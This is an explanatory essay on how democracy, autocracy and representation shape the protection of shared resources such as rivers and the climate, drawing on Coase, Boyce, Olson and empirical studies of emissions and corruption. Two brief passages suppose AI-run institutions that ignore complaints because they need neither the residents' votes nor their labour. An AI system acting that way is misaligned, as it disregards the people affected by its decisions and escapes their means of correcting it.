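# Political representation and environmental outcomes in democracies, autocracies and AI-run institutions

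## How damage to a shared resource becomes a political question

Air, rivers, forests and the climate are commons, which are resources that many people depend on but no single user has enough reason to protect. They usually deteriorate because of decisions by people who bear little of the damage, such as executives whose company burns coal or officials who license logging. Political institutions partly determine whether the people who do bear the damage can influence those decisions, so many researchers have studied whether the environment fares better in democracies than in autocracies. Baragwanath and Gulzar (2026) surveyed this research in *Democracy and the Environment* and found at best a weakly positive correlation between democracy and environmental outcomes. They argue that democracy is "too coarse a category" to account for the differences between countries.

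Suppose a factory discharges untreated waste into a river, and a town downstream drinks the water and fishes in it. Treating the waste would cost the factory $300,000 a year. The pollution costs the town $500,000 a year in filtration, lost fish and illness, or $100 for each of its 5,000 households. Treatment would leave the two sides together $200,000 a year better off, but the factory's owner would pay the whole bill and receive none of the benefit.

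The town's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The remedy, a cleaner river, is a public good. *Linking democracy and biodiversity conservation* (Rydén, Zizka and colleagues, 2019) defines a public good as one from which it is hard to exclude people and which does not run short as more people enjoy it. Nobody can reserve the cleaner river for the households that helped to pay for it, and one family's swim takes nothing from another's. The river's capacity to absorb waste does run short, because a second factory upstream uses up some of what was left. Economists often call a resource that runs short in this way a common-pool resource. The word "commons" covers both cases, since nobody can fence off the river and charge for looking after it.

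### Why the town and the factory may never strike a bargain

The two sides could in principle settle the matter themselves, without politics, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase treats the harm as reciprocal. Protecting the town harms the factory, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. In his example, which assumes that bargaining costs nothing, a rancher's third steer would destroy an extra $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crop. If the rancher is liable for damage, he must pay the farmer $3 in compensation if he keeps the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size.

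The same reasoning applies to the river. If the factory is liable, it would rather spend $300,000 on treatment than $500,000 on damages. If it is not liable, the town can offer it between $300,000 and $500,000 to treat its waste, and the owner gains by accepting. The law determines who pays, but the river ends up equally clean under either rule.

Bargaining can work when the parties are few. *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a market-leaning think tank, gives the example of a paper mill and a water treatment facility on the same river. The two can identify each other, compare ways of dealing with the waste and perhaps agree that the mill should install a new filter. They may also find a cheaper solution than either first had in mind.

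A town of 5,000 households is in a worse position. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because someone has to find the other parties, inform them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the river example, a deal gains each household $40, so no deal happens if organising and policing it costs more than that per household. Households are also tempted to free-ride, because one that keeps its $60 share of the treatment bill still gets the cleaner river if enough of the others pay. A private settlement becomes very hard to reach if there are a dozen more factories, or victims who do not yet know that they are ill.

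When bargaining is too expensive, the initial legal position matters a great deal because the parties can no longer change it by trading. Legislatures and courts decide that position. Coase uses an example from an earlier economist, Arthur Pigou, who described railway engines throwing sparks into the surrounding woods without compensation to the owners. Coase replied that this could happen in Britain only because Parliament had authorized railways to run steam engines, which relieved them of liability for such fires unless they had been negligent. An act of 1905 made an exception for farmland. On this account, the uncompensated damage resulted from a political choice.

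Coase thought economists overestimated the benefits of regulation. He warned that officials are fallible and open to political pressure, and held that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course. This is a serious objection to assuming that a public authority will protect the river. It also raises the question of whose losses the authority counts when it compares the harms.

### Representation with and without democracy

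Political representation here means arrangements that make decision-makers take account of the interests of the people they decide for. This is close to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's definition of representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Scholars dispute nearly every part of that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes disagreement over whether representatives should do what people say they want or what is good for them. These can conflict when a factory pollutes a river, since residents may want to keep the factory's jobs and not know that there is solvent in their water.

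Elections are the familiar way of securing representation, because voters authorise someone to act for them and can later remove that person. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, contrasts this reliance on sanctions with a selection model, in which people choose a representative who already wants what they want. For example, a mayor who swims in the river has her own reason to keep it clean, so voters need to monitor her less. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, writing about international organisations, list seven mechanisms of accountability, including non-electoral ones such as courts, funders, markets and public reputation. A channel is a route by which affected people (those who bear the harm, whether or not they have a vote) influence a decision. The main channels are elections, the press, civil society, courts and protest.

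Democracy and representation therefore only partly overlap. Suppose a national border runs between the factory and the town. The factory's country may hold free and fair elections, and its government may respond closely to its voters, but nobody in the town has a vote there. Children and resident foreigners may also have no vote, even if they live in the same country as the factory.

An autocracy can also respond to some of the people it governs. Baragwanath and Gulzar point to China, where state capacity and political incentives have at times combined to produce targeted environmental improvements. If the rulers want a river clean, a town on it benefits, but the town has much less recourse than it would in a democracy if they change their minds.

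### How researchers score regimes

To compare countries, researchers need a score for how democratic each one is. Most of these scores come from three sources, which measure different things.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, builds its main index from the judgements of country experts and from factual records. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, set out five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (X). The formula is

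Index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half of the index multiplies the components, so a low score on one lowers the whole product. The second half is a weighted average, in which a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A country that scores 1 on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0.2, has a product of 0.2 and a weighted average of 0.8. Its index is 0.5, which is roughly where researchers begin to call a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense.

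Coppedge and colleagues defend the averaging half by arguing that losing one political channel is less serious when the others stay open. Their example is directly relevant to the town. Switzerland denied women the national vote before 1971, but women could still join associations, protest and read independent newspapers, freedoms that people in Mussolini's Italy lacked.

Experts can disagree or apply different standards. Our World in Data's *The 'Varieties of Democracy' data* explains that V-Dem puts the experts' ratings of real and hypothetical countries, along with their stated uncertainty, into a statistical model that produces a best estimate with upper and lower bounds. Even with this model, the index gives a whole country one number for the year, so a town whose only newspaper belongs to the factory's owner gets the same score as the capital. V-Dem also publishes indices for liberal,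 participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy, but it has not managed to fully measure the principle that a majority must not disregard minorities, which a small town downstream of a large employer depends on.

The older Polity project places regimes on a scale from −10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. *The Polity Project*, a University of Central Florida library guide, describes six component measures, which cover how a country recruits its chief executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. The data cover only central government and omit parts of the population that do not yet take an effective part in national politics, which could easily include a fishing village with no party or lobby. The Polity5 manual covers 1800 to 2018, according to the software documentation demcon's *get_polity5*, so that edition has no data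 on recent years.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* (2026) scores 195 countries and 13 territories on 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, each worth up to 4 points. Some of the guidance to its analysts comes close to the river case, such as considering whether major employers control their workers' political choices. But Freedom House rates the freedoms that individuals enjoy and deliberately does not rate government performance, so a country with polluted rivers can still be rated Free. This is an advantage for environmental research, because if clean water raised a country's freedom score, we would learn very little from finding that free countries have clean water.

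### Promises and results

A policy output is what a government adopts, such as a law, a target or a treaty. An environmental outcome is what happens to the environment, such as the level of a pollutant or the extent of a forest. A limit on a factory's discharge into a river is an output, but the river may stay just as polluted if the government never sends an inspector. An outcome can also improve without any policy, as when the factory closes in a recession.

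Studies seem to reach different conclusions about democracy depending on whether they measure a government's commitments or the state of the environment. Rydén and colleagues reviewed 58 statistical studies of democracy and biodiversity. Eight dealt with protected areas, which reflect a government's commitment better than the state of the country's wildlife. Four of the eight found more protection, or more effective protection, in more democratic countries, and none found a clearly negative link. The 37 studies of deforestation disagreed more. Nine linked democracy to more forest loss, five linked it to less, six found no significant relationship and 17 gave mixed results. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally, and eight is a small number. Still, the contrast fits the suspicion that people affected by environmental damage can get a government to promise protection more easily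 than they can get it to deliver.

National pollution figures can improve while the total harm does not. If a company moves its dirtiest process from one town to a plant on another country's river, the first town gets clean water and a town abroad gets the waste. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger argue in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* that this kind of offshoring accounts for part of democracies' lower recorded emissions.

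Distance and delay can also weaken the political pressure to reduce pollution. Dead fish below an outflow pipe are local and visible, and the people who see them often live under the same government as the factory. If a solvent causes cancer after 20 years, voters have nothing to react to before the next election. The factory's carbon dioxide spreads over the whole planet and does much of its damage to people who live elsewhere or later. A country that suffers 1 percent of the world's climate damage bears about 1 percent of the harm from its own emissions but pays the full cost of cutting them. Its government could represent its present citizens faithfully and still do little to cut emissions. So evidence that democracies clean up rivers would not show that they protect the climate.

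### A complaint from the town

Suppose residents find dead fish along the bank. Someone sends photographs to the regional newspaper, and a reporter has the water tested above and below the factory. Until the article appears, each household knows only that its own water smells odd. The article shows residents that they share a problem and where it comes from. Informing the town this way requires a newspaper that can afford the test and survive losing the factory's advertising.

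A few residents then form a group. They collect small donations, hire a chemist and ask for a meeting with the regulator. Most of the town still free-rides, but a handful of committed people can provide the time and money needed to organise, as long as the law allows them to form a group.

If the regulator does nothing, the group can sue. Under the common law that Coase discusses, a business may cause its neighbours some discomfort, but it is liable if its conduct is unreasonable given its usefulness and the harm it causes. A judge could order the factory to stop or to pay. But the legislature can rule out this remedy in advance by authorising the conduct. Coase cites a 1930 Massachusetts judgment that landowners had to tolerate, without compensation, certain noise, smoke and odours that the legislature had authorised. If a statute permits the discharge, the town may have to get the statute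 changed.

The town's complaint about the factory's discharges then becomes an election issue. A candidate promises a strict limit on them, and the sitting member has to decide whether to match the promise. The factory's workers vote too, and so do people elsewhere in the district who value the taxes it pays and never see the river. Rydén and colleagues stress that democratic institutions offer the same opportunities to every side. The factory's owner can buy advertisements, fund an association and hire lawyers, and the legal checks that stop a government from acting arbitrarily can also slow it down when the river needs quick action. These institutions give the town a way to get the harm it suffers considered, but the town may still lose, and sometimes it should. If treatment cost $5 million a year to prevent $500,000 of harm, the money would do more good elsewhere.

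Each of these channels ends with people who have some reason to listen, such as a judge with a duty to hear the case or a politician who wants to keep a seat. An AI-run institution is a firm, agency or state in which AI systems make most of the decisions and carry out most of the operations. If such systems ran the factory, issued its permit and handled the town's complaints, the article and the petition might reach an institution that needed neither the residents' votes nor their labour, and using these channels could change nothing. Automation alone would not cause this, since people could design the systems to give weight to harm downstream and could keep the power to overrule them.

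## Why a ruler would protect or sacrifice a commons

A town's polluted river stays dirty unless whoever holds power has a reason to clean it, however well the town organises. Since the early 1990s, economists and political scientists have built formal models of what that reason could be. The "ruler" in these models can be a dictator, a cabinet or a majority of voters, and doesn't need to care about rivers. The ruler's choice depends instead on their income, their hold on power and their relationship to the people who bear the damage.

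### What a strict standard costs the person in charge

*Political Institutions and Pollution Control* (Congleton, 1992) compares the pollution standard a dictator would choose with the one the median voter would choose. The median voter is the person in the middle when voters line up by how strict a standard they want, so that person's choice can win a majority. According to *Can autocracies save climate?* (Comerford and Dzido, 2025), tightening the standard in this model at first raises national income, for instance because workers are healthier, but past a certain point lowers it, because firms have to switch to less productive equipment. Beyond that point, the dictator wants to stop tightening sooner than the median voter does, because he receives a larger share of national income and so loses more when it falls.

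Suppose a stricter standard would cost a country of a million people $10 million a year. A dictator who takes a fifth of national income would lose $2 million. A voter with an average income would lose $10. If both breathe the same air, the voter gets the same improvement for far less money.

Congleton also assumes that the dictator has a shorter time horizon than the voter. This matters because the costs of environmental policy come early and most of the gains come later. Suppose a measure would cost a ruler $1 million today and bring him $3 million in ten years if he is still in power. With a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, he has about a 35 percent chance of lasting that long, so the gain is worth about $1.05 million to him and he adopts the measure. With a 20 percent chance each year, the gain is worth only about $320,000, so he rejects it.

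In *Inequality as a Cause of Environmental Degradation*, Boyce (1994) argues that a dictator who fears being overthrown may save carefully and still strip his country's forests, because he can keep his savings safe in Swiss banks but can't take the forest with him. Boyce's example is the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos. Loggers felled the country's hardwood forests with little effort to limit the damage, and revenue from timber exports collapsed in the early 1980s because the accessible trees had nearly run out. Marcos held power for two decades, so the argument depends on how insecure he felt, which is hard to observe.

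Income also affects how much people want clean air, and this could reverse Congleton's result. A dictator may be rich enough to want cleaner air, while a voter who struggles to pay for food may prefer a factory job. *Democratization, environmental and income inequality* (2015), a theoretical paper, analyses what happens when power moves from a rich autocrat to a poorer voter. A price effect favours stricter standards, because the voter gives up less income for them. An income effect favours laxer ones, because the voter has less to spend on anything. Democratization can therefore improve or worsen the environment, depending on which effect is larger.

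### When a selfish ruler pays for public goods

A ruler who takes a large share of national income can have a reason to look after the country. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) compares roving bandits, who steal what they can and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and collects taxes. The stationary bandit wants his subjects to produce more next year, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and pays for order and other public goods. Olson calls this stake in the territory an "encompassing interest".

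McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a formal model. Their autocrat chooses a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods, so as to maximise

t × r(t) × Y(G) − G

Y(G) is the income the country could produce if it spent G on public goods. r(t) is the fraction of that income people actually produce, which falls as taxes rise because work then pays less. The autocrat keeps whatever tax he doesn't spend. A ruling majority maximises the same expression plus its own after-tax earnings, (1 − t) × r(t) × F × Y(G), where F is the fraction of the country's market income that the majority earns.

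A ruling majority will fund some projects that an autocrat would not. An autocrat who taxes income at 50 percent receives 50 cents of every extra dollar the country produces. He will spend a dollar on sewers only if it raises national income by at least $2, so he leaves projects that would return between $1 and $2 unbuilt. Now suppose a majority earns half of market income and taxes at 25 percent. It receives 25 cents of each extra dollar in tax and half of the remaining 75 cents in earnings, for a total of 62.5 cents. It therefore funds any project that returns at least $1.60 per dollar spent. McGuire and Olson prove that a ruling majority always takes less from others than an autocrat would. If its share of income is large enough, it takes nothing from them and provides the ideal level of public goods.

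This gives a selfish ruler a reason to control pollution that makes workers too ill to work, since sick workers pay less tax, but no reason to protect a river for retired anglers, whose enjoyment of it isn't taxable income. The two accounts of income share are therefore compatible. A ruler with a large share of national income should be keener than others on protection that raises output, and more hostile to protection that lowers it. Comerford and Dzido also note that McGuire and Olson assume a ruler with a long horizon. Without that assumption, the stationary bandit would have reason to seize what he could while in power, much as a roving bandit would.

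### How many supporters a leader needs

Rulers need supporters as well as income. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A one-party state may let every adult vote and still have a winning coalition of a few hundred officers and party officials.

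In this theory, leaders with small coalitions concentrate on private rewards for their supporters, while leaders with large ones put more emphasis on effective public policy. Suppose a leader can spend $10 million either on cleaning up a river, which is worth $50 to each person, or on cash for supporters. With 100 supporters, each would get $100,000, far more than the clean river is worth to them. With a million supporters, each would get only $10, so the leader would win more gratitude by cleaning the river.

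A larger coalition is more likely to include some of the people harmed by pollution, but even a majority can leave out a whole town downstream. A leader with a million supporters, all of them upstream, may please them most with cheap electricity from the plant that pollutes the river. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, also dispute the evidence that coalition size accounts for most of democracy's effects. They argue that the statistical technique behind this claim omits relevant variables and so biases the results. Their criticism weakens the case for replacing "democracy" with coalition size, but leaders still have the incentive that follows from the arithmetic.

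### Decisions weighted by power

Boyce proposes that societies decide about pollution according to the relative power of the people who gain from it and the people who lose. Similarly, if two people share an office and one enjoys cigars while the other hates smoke, how much smoking goes on probably depends on which of them is the boss. Boyce calls this a power-weighted social decision rule. In a later restatement, Boyce (2023) describes the rule as maximising net benefits after weighting each person's gains and losses by that person's political influence.

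Under this rule, if winners and losers have equal power, the result is what an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend. If the losers have no power, the winners pollute for as long as it benefits them, as they would in an unregulated market where nobody can bargain.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. It applies Boyce's rule, but the set-up and numbers are an illustration and not his own. Let e be the emissions from a factory. The owners gain 20e − e², in thousands of dollars a year, because each extra unit of output is worth less to them than the one before. Residents lose e², because each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the one before. The ruler counts the owners' gain in full and the residents' loss at a political weight w. The weight is 1 if a resident's dollar counts as much as an owner's, and 0 if the ruler ignores residents altogether. Some of the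 damage may also fall on the ruler personally, and s is that share. The ruler then picks the e that maximises

20e − e² − (w + s)e²

One more unit of emissions adds 20 − 2e to the owners' gain and 2(w + s)e to the loss that the ruler counts. The ruler stops where the two are equal, which gives

e = 10 / (1 + w + s)

| Weight on residents (w) | Ruler's own exposure (s) | Emissions (e) | Residents' loss | Net gain to society |
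|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| 0 | 0.1 | about 9.1 | about 83 | about 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

When the ruler ignores the residents, the factory does as much damage as it brings its owners in profit. Raising the weight on residents' losses from 0 to 0.25 cuts emissions by only a fifth, but society gains 32 of a possible 50. This is because the last units of pollution are nearly worthless to the owners and very harmful to the town: raising emissions from 8 to 10 earns the owners 4 and does 36 in damage to residents. With curves of this shape, even weak representation can prevent a lot of harm.

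At e = 8, one more unit would benefit the owners by 4 and harm the residents by 16. Boyce would infer from this ratio that the owners are four times as powerful as the residents. He admits that this is circular, because he infers power from the outcome it is supposed to explain. But he argues that the rule is still testable, because it predicts that the same kinds of people will lose out repeatedly. He cites a 1987 finding that hazardous-waste sites in the United States were disproportionately in places where racial minorities lived. Torras and Boyce (1998) later tested the idea across countries with seven indicators of air and water quality and reported support for it.

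The same numbers illustrate Congleton's argument. Suppose the ruler ignores the residents and bears a tenth of the damage, but takes only part of the owners' gain. If he takes a tenth of it, he chooses e = 5, the best level for society. If he takes half, he chooses about 8.3, because he gains more from pollution but still bears a tenth of the damage.

### Why unequal power doesn't cancel out

Powerful people sometimes suffer from pollution too, and then they can hold it below the efficient level. Boyce thinks that too little pollution in some places doesn't cancel out too much in others, and extending the example shows one of his reasons. If one town has a weight of 0.25 and another has a weight of 4, emissions are 8 in the weak town and 2 in the powerful one. The total is 10, the same as if both towns had a weight of 1, but the total damage is 68 instead of 50 because concentrated pollution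 does more harm. Each town's net gain is also 32 instead of 50.

Boyce adds that powerful polluters are more common than powerful victims, since wealth tends to bring power and the rich own most of the factories. Mistakes in the polluters' favour are also harder to reverse, because a country can permit more logging later but can't bring back an extinct species. He acknowledges cases in the other direction, such as Dhaka in 1975, where he watched the authorities bulldoze shantytowns and truck the residents to distant camps in the name of "beautification".

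Equal political weight might still not give a poor town equal protection. Economists often measure the cost of pollution by what people would pay to avoid it, and poor people can't pay as much. If the residents in the example became poorer and would pay only half as much to avoid the same smoke, their measured loss would be 0.5e². A ruler who weighted everyone's dollars equally would then allow emissions of 6.7 instead of 5, though the same smoke would harm the residents' lungs just as much.

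For these reasons Boyce predicts that wider inequalities of wealth and power lead to more environmental damage overall. The claim about wealth needs qualifying, because Nicolli and Gilli (2022) found that reducing income inequality helps lower emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrous oxide only in rich countries. One possible explanation, from research reviewed by Kinda (2019) in *Democracy and Environmental Quality*, is that poorer households may use energy less efficiently, so raising their incomes can increase pollution. More equal power could still help a town defend its river, even where more equal incomes would raise total emissions.

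### Breathing the same air

The formula suggests that having to breathe the town's air gives a ruler only a weak reason to keep it clean. An exposure (s) of 0.1 means that he bears a tenth of the whole town's loss. If he suffers only as much as one of 5,000 households, s is 0.0002 and he chooses emissions of 9.998, almost the same as if he had no exposure. Shared exposure substantially reduces emissions only when the ruling group is large or when its members would pay far more to protect their own health than residents could afford to pay to protect theirs. The second condition is quite plausible for a very rich ruler, as long as he can't avoid the pollution by buying air filters or a house upwind.

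*Democratization, environmental and income inequality* considers two classes with different exposure to pollution. In this case, the effect of democratization depends on whether the newly decisive voter is more exposed than the autocrat was. Standards should tighten if power passes from an autocrat who lives far from a smelter to people who live beside it. They may loosen if the new voters also live far away and work for companies that buy the smelter's metal. Comerford and Dzido describe a related 2003 model by Eriksson and Persson, in which a privileged group lives in the cleaner areas and makes the decisions in a non-democracy. In that model, a wider gap in exposure increases pollution in non-democracies and has no effect on pollution in democracies.

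### Four conditions for protection

These models suggest that decision-makers are more likely to protect a commons if they know of the harm, can be punished for it, depend on the people who suffer it, or suffer it themselves. They don't need to meet all four conditions, but almost nothing can replace knowledge of the harm.

We can see this by letting k be the fraction of the damage that the ruler knows about. The choice becomes

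e = 10 / (1 + k(w + s))

If k is 0, emissions are 10 whatever the values of w and s. A well-meaning ruler who doesn't know about the solvent in the river behaves just like one who doesn't care. Shared exposure can supply some of the missing knowledge when the harm is obvious, such as when the ruler can smell the river, but not when the poison has no taste or smell.

The other three conditions can partly substitute for one another. Punishment and dependence both raise w, and the formula adds w to s, so a ruler with w = 0.25 and no exposure makes the same choice as one with s = 0.25 and no interest in the residents. But each condition works only under certain circumstances.

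The threat of revolt can substitute for the threat of losing an election. Klick (2002), in *Autocrats and the Environment or It's Easy Being Green*, modelled an autocrat who can prolong his rule by keeping people content. Clean air is a useful concession because it placates people without giving them anything they could use in a revolt. Klick's autocrat gives up some income to stay in power longer, so he sets stricter standards than more democratic regimes do, the opposite of Congleton's result. The threat of revolt probably works only for harms that make people angry enough to take the risk, and people also have to know about the harm and whom to blame for it.

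Smith and Bueno de Mesquita point out in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a ruler who fears revolution can either buy off potential revolutionaries with more public goods or restrict the public goods that help people coordinate, such as a free press, transparency and freedom of assembly. If the ruler restricts these, residents lose information about the river and the means to act on it.

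Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that which course a ruler takes depends partly on where his money comes from. A ruler who needs people's labour and taxes has to be careful about repression that stops them from working. One with a large oil income can manage longer without their cooperation. Kakenmaster adds in *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* that oil and gas money gives dictators a direct reason to avoid climate action, since it pays for the repression and favours that keep them in power.

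A ruler's dependence on people can protect them even if they have no vote and no way to organise, because the ruler loses something when they fall ill or leave. But it protects them only from harms that reduce what the ruler needs from them. A mining company that needs healthy miners has a reason to filter the dust in the shaft, but not to clean up the lake where the miners' parents fish. The protection also ends when the ruler finds a substitute for them, such as foreign workers or machines.

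Of the reasons a ruler might protect a commons, shared exposure to the harm depends least on the people affected, since it can protect them even if they have no votes or useful skills. That protection can end without warning, because they have no say over whether the ruler moves upwind. An AI decision-maker would not share their exposure, and if it also needed no workers, it would lack a second reason for restraint.

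People not yet born can't punish a ruler, and no present ruler needs their labour or shares their losses. Their interests affect a ruler's decisions only if living people care about them.

### Why responsive governments may still pollute

A government that gives people what they want will protect a commons only if they want it protected more than they want what they would have to give up. Voters in the US state of Washington rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. We can't tell from these votes alone whether they undervalued the climate or disliked these specific proposals. But it is hard to persuade any electorate to accept a carbon tax, because fuel prices rise at once and most of the benefit goes to other people.

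Better government can also increase pollution by making a country richer. Comerford and Dzido added climate damage to McGuire and Olson's model and simulated the years from 2020 to 2100, treating the level of democracy as the weight that rulers put on everyone else's consumption. The full autocracy emitted 29 percent less in total than the full democracy because heavy taxation held back its economy. The democracy produced 85 percent more by 2100 and emitted less for each unit of output. When Comerford and Dzido made climate damage much more severe and let both governments know this from the start, the democracy emitted 16 percent less in total than the autocracy.

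They chose most of their parameters arbitrarily, so the percentages are not forecasts. The reversal still shows that giving weight to people's consumption protects the climate only when the damage to that consumption is large and the government knows about it early. *Does Democratization Benefit the Environment in the Long-Run* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its more democratic regimes have the highest incomes and the highest pollution unless a relatively large share of public transfers goes to cleaning up. Kinda found signs of the same tension in data on 122 countries, where democracy helped the environment directly but harmed it indirectly by raising investment and lowering inequality.

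Majorities can also pollute minorities. In McGuire and Olson's model, any ruling majority except the most encompassing kind taxes everyone else for its own benefit, and dumping waste on them is another way to benefit at their expense. If a government can win with the 60 percent of voters who live upwind of a factory, it can ignore the interests of the other 40 percent even when elections are honest. The minority is then safe only if its votes might decide a close election, or if the majority depends on it or has moral qualms about harming it. Otherwise the minority needs a right that the majority can't easily vote away.

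Elected leaders may also have short horizons, which weakens Congleton's assumption that autocrats are the impatient ones. A minister who faces an election in two years has little to gain from a treatment plant that opens in five, and can announce an ambitious target whose costs will fall on a successor. Povitkina (2015) argues that a capable bureaucracy can offset this in democracies, because permanent officials keep long-term policies going when governments change. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has no electoral cycle to plan around, but an insecure one may have a shorter horizon than any minister. A ruler's horizon seems to depend less on whether the country holds elections than on how likely the ruler is to be in power when the results arrive, and on whether anything obliges the next government to continue the work.

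## What comparisons between countries show

The formal models give reasons why democracies might protect the environment better or worse than autocracies do, so researchers have turned to data. They usually collect a democracy score and a measure of pollution for about a hundred countries. They then run a regression, a statistical method that estimates how pollution varies with the democracy score among countries with similar incomes, populations and other characteristics. A regression can show that democracy and pollution vary together, but it is much harder to tell whether one causes the other.

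### Early results pointed both ways

Midlarsky (1998), in *Democracy and the Environment: An Empirical Assessment*, used six measures to test the belief that democracy is good for the environment. That belief had gained support when the fall of communism revealed how badly communist governments had polluted their countries. More democratic countries had more deforestation, higher carbon dioxide emissions and more soil erosion by water, but they had also protected more land. Democracy made no significant difference to the other two measures, freshwater availability and soil erosion by chemicals.

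Li and Reuveny (2006) found less deforestation in more democratic countries, the opposite of Midlarsky's result. Rydén and colleagues report that Li and Reuveny's analysis covered 134 countries between 1980 and 2000, while Midlarsky's covered 75 between 1981 and 1990. Both results could be correct, since the samples and periods differ.

The evidence on city air is more favourable to democracy. In *Effects of political institutions on air quality*, Bernauer and Koubi (2009) studied sulphur dioxide concentrations in 107 cities in 42 countries between 1971 and 1996, and found cleaner air in more democratic countries. Among democracies, air was cleaner where green parties were strong and dirtier where labour unions were strong. Sulphur dioxide is a favourable test for democracy because the people whose lungs it irritates often live under the same government as the power plant that emits it.

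Democracies also did consistently better when researchers measured what governments promised, though signing a treaty is much easier for a government than closing a coal plant. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, found that democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties, comply better with reporting rules on trade in endangered species and make more environmental information available. The results held for four measures of democracy, and with or without developed countries in the sample.

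### Better climate policies, weak evidence of lower emissions

Later research on climate change shows the same gap between promises and results. *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024) reviewed 72 articles and book chapters from more than two decades. Democracies tended to adopt better climate policies than autocracies, but the evidence that democracy reduces carbon dioxide emissions was weak. Economic growth, income distribution, the energy mix and corruption all influenced climate performance significantly more than the level of democracy did. In fast-growing developing countries, democracy did little to limit the emissions from growth.

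Lindvall and Karlsson also report that none of the studies they reviewed gave evidence that autocracies perform better on climate policy. Some writers argue that only an authoritarian government could impose the necessary sacrifices. Midlarsky's carbon dioxide result does not establish this, because it concerned emissions and not whether autocracies were trying to reduce them.

Escher and Walter-Rogg (2018), in *Does the Conceptualization and Measurement of Democracy Quality Matter*, looked for the part of democracy that produces these commitments. They compared 99 countries that Freedom House had rated free or partly free in most years of their study, so the sample included few full autocracies. They scored each country separately on elections, checks and balances, civil rights and political rights. Their measure of political rights includes free expression, free media and an independent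 civil society. Countries with stronger political rights cooperated more in climate diplomacy, for example by ratifying treaties promptly and paying their contributions on time. None of the four dimensions did much to explain emissions. Escher and Walter-Rogg had expected this, partly because the public can see whether a government has ratified a treaty more easily than whether it is cutting emissions.

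More recent work suggests that democracy helps mainly in rich countries. Islam, in *How Reliable Is the Democracy-Climate Nexus?*, used six democracy indices and separated a country's long-run level of democracy from its short-run changes. Countries with higher long-run levels emitted less carbon dioxide per person, but the association was much weaker in low-income countries. Barbier (2024), in the conference paper *Greenness and Democracy*, found that rich democracies were more likely than poor ones to adopt green policies between 1995 and 2020. His measures included the share of economic stimulus spending devoted to green projects. Barbier argues that people become more willing to pay for such policies as their incomes rise. Islam also emphasises administrative capacity, which richer countries tend to have more of.

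### When corruption cancels the benefit

*The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina, 2018) tested whether democracy's association with lower emissions depends on corruption, because a law against pollution achieves little if a factory can bribe the inspector. The study used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and scored each country from 0 to 10 on democracy and on absence of corruption.

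When Povitkina compared countries' long-run averages without considering corruption, each extra point of democracy went with about 11 percent lower carbon dioxide emissions per person. When she added corruption to the model, the figure shrank to about 7 percent and was only marginally significant, meaning that chance could more easily explain it. In her final model, she allowed the association with democracy to vary with corruption. Her estimates imply that one more point of democracy changes the logarithm of emissions per person by

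0.101 − 0.028 × (absence of corruption)

In a country with very little corruption (a score of 9 on absence of corruption), one more point of democracy is associated with about 14 percent lower emissions. In a corrupt country (a score of 3), it is associated with about 2 percent higher emissions, a difference that is not statistically significant. The association with lower emissions becomes statistically significant only above a score of about 6, roughly Slovakia's level, and only about 35 percent of the sample scores that high. Povitkina concludes that among corrupt countries, such as democratic Jamaica and authoritarian Azerbaijan, democracy makes no difference to emissions.

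Low corruption doesn't seem to reduce emissions without democracy either. Povitkina found no significant difference in emissions between more and less corrupt autocracies. An honest bureaucracy carries out its government's orders efficiently, but those orders may not include cutting emissions.

Povitkina uses Brazil to illustrate how corruption can stop a democracy from keeping its promises. Deforestation produced about two-thirds of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Brazil had laws to protect its forests and a national plan to reduce the damage, but local officials took bribes to permit land clearance, and illegal logging continued.

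Her evidence is weaker on what happens when a country changes, because about 78 percent of the variation in her data is between countries rather than within them. When she followed countries over time, the extra benefit of combining democracy with low corruption was no longer statistically significant. Emissions also tended to rise when corruption fell, possibly because less corruption lets industry grow in poorer countries.

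A review of 200 studies by Sundström, Harring and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Povitkina, supports the broader claim that corruption harms the climate. They concluded that corruption raises emissions and damages the forests and oceans that absorb carbon. It leads governments to write less ambitious climate policies, and it makes those policies less effective because fewer people comply.

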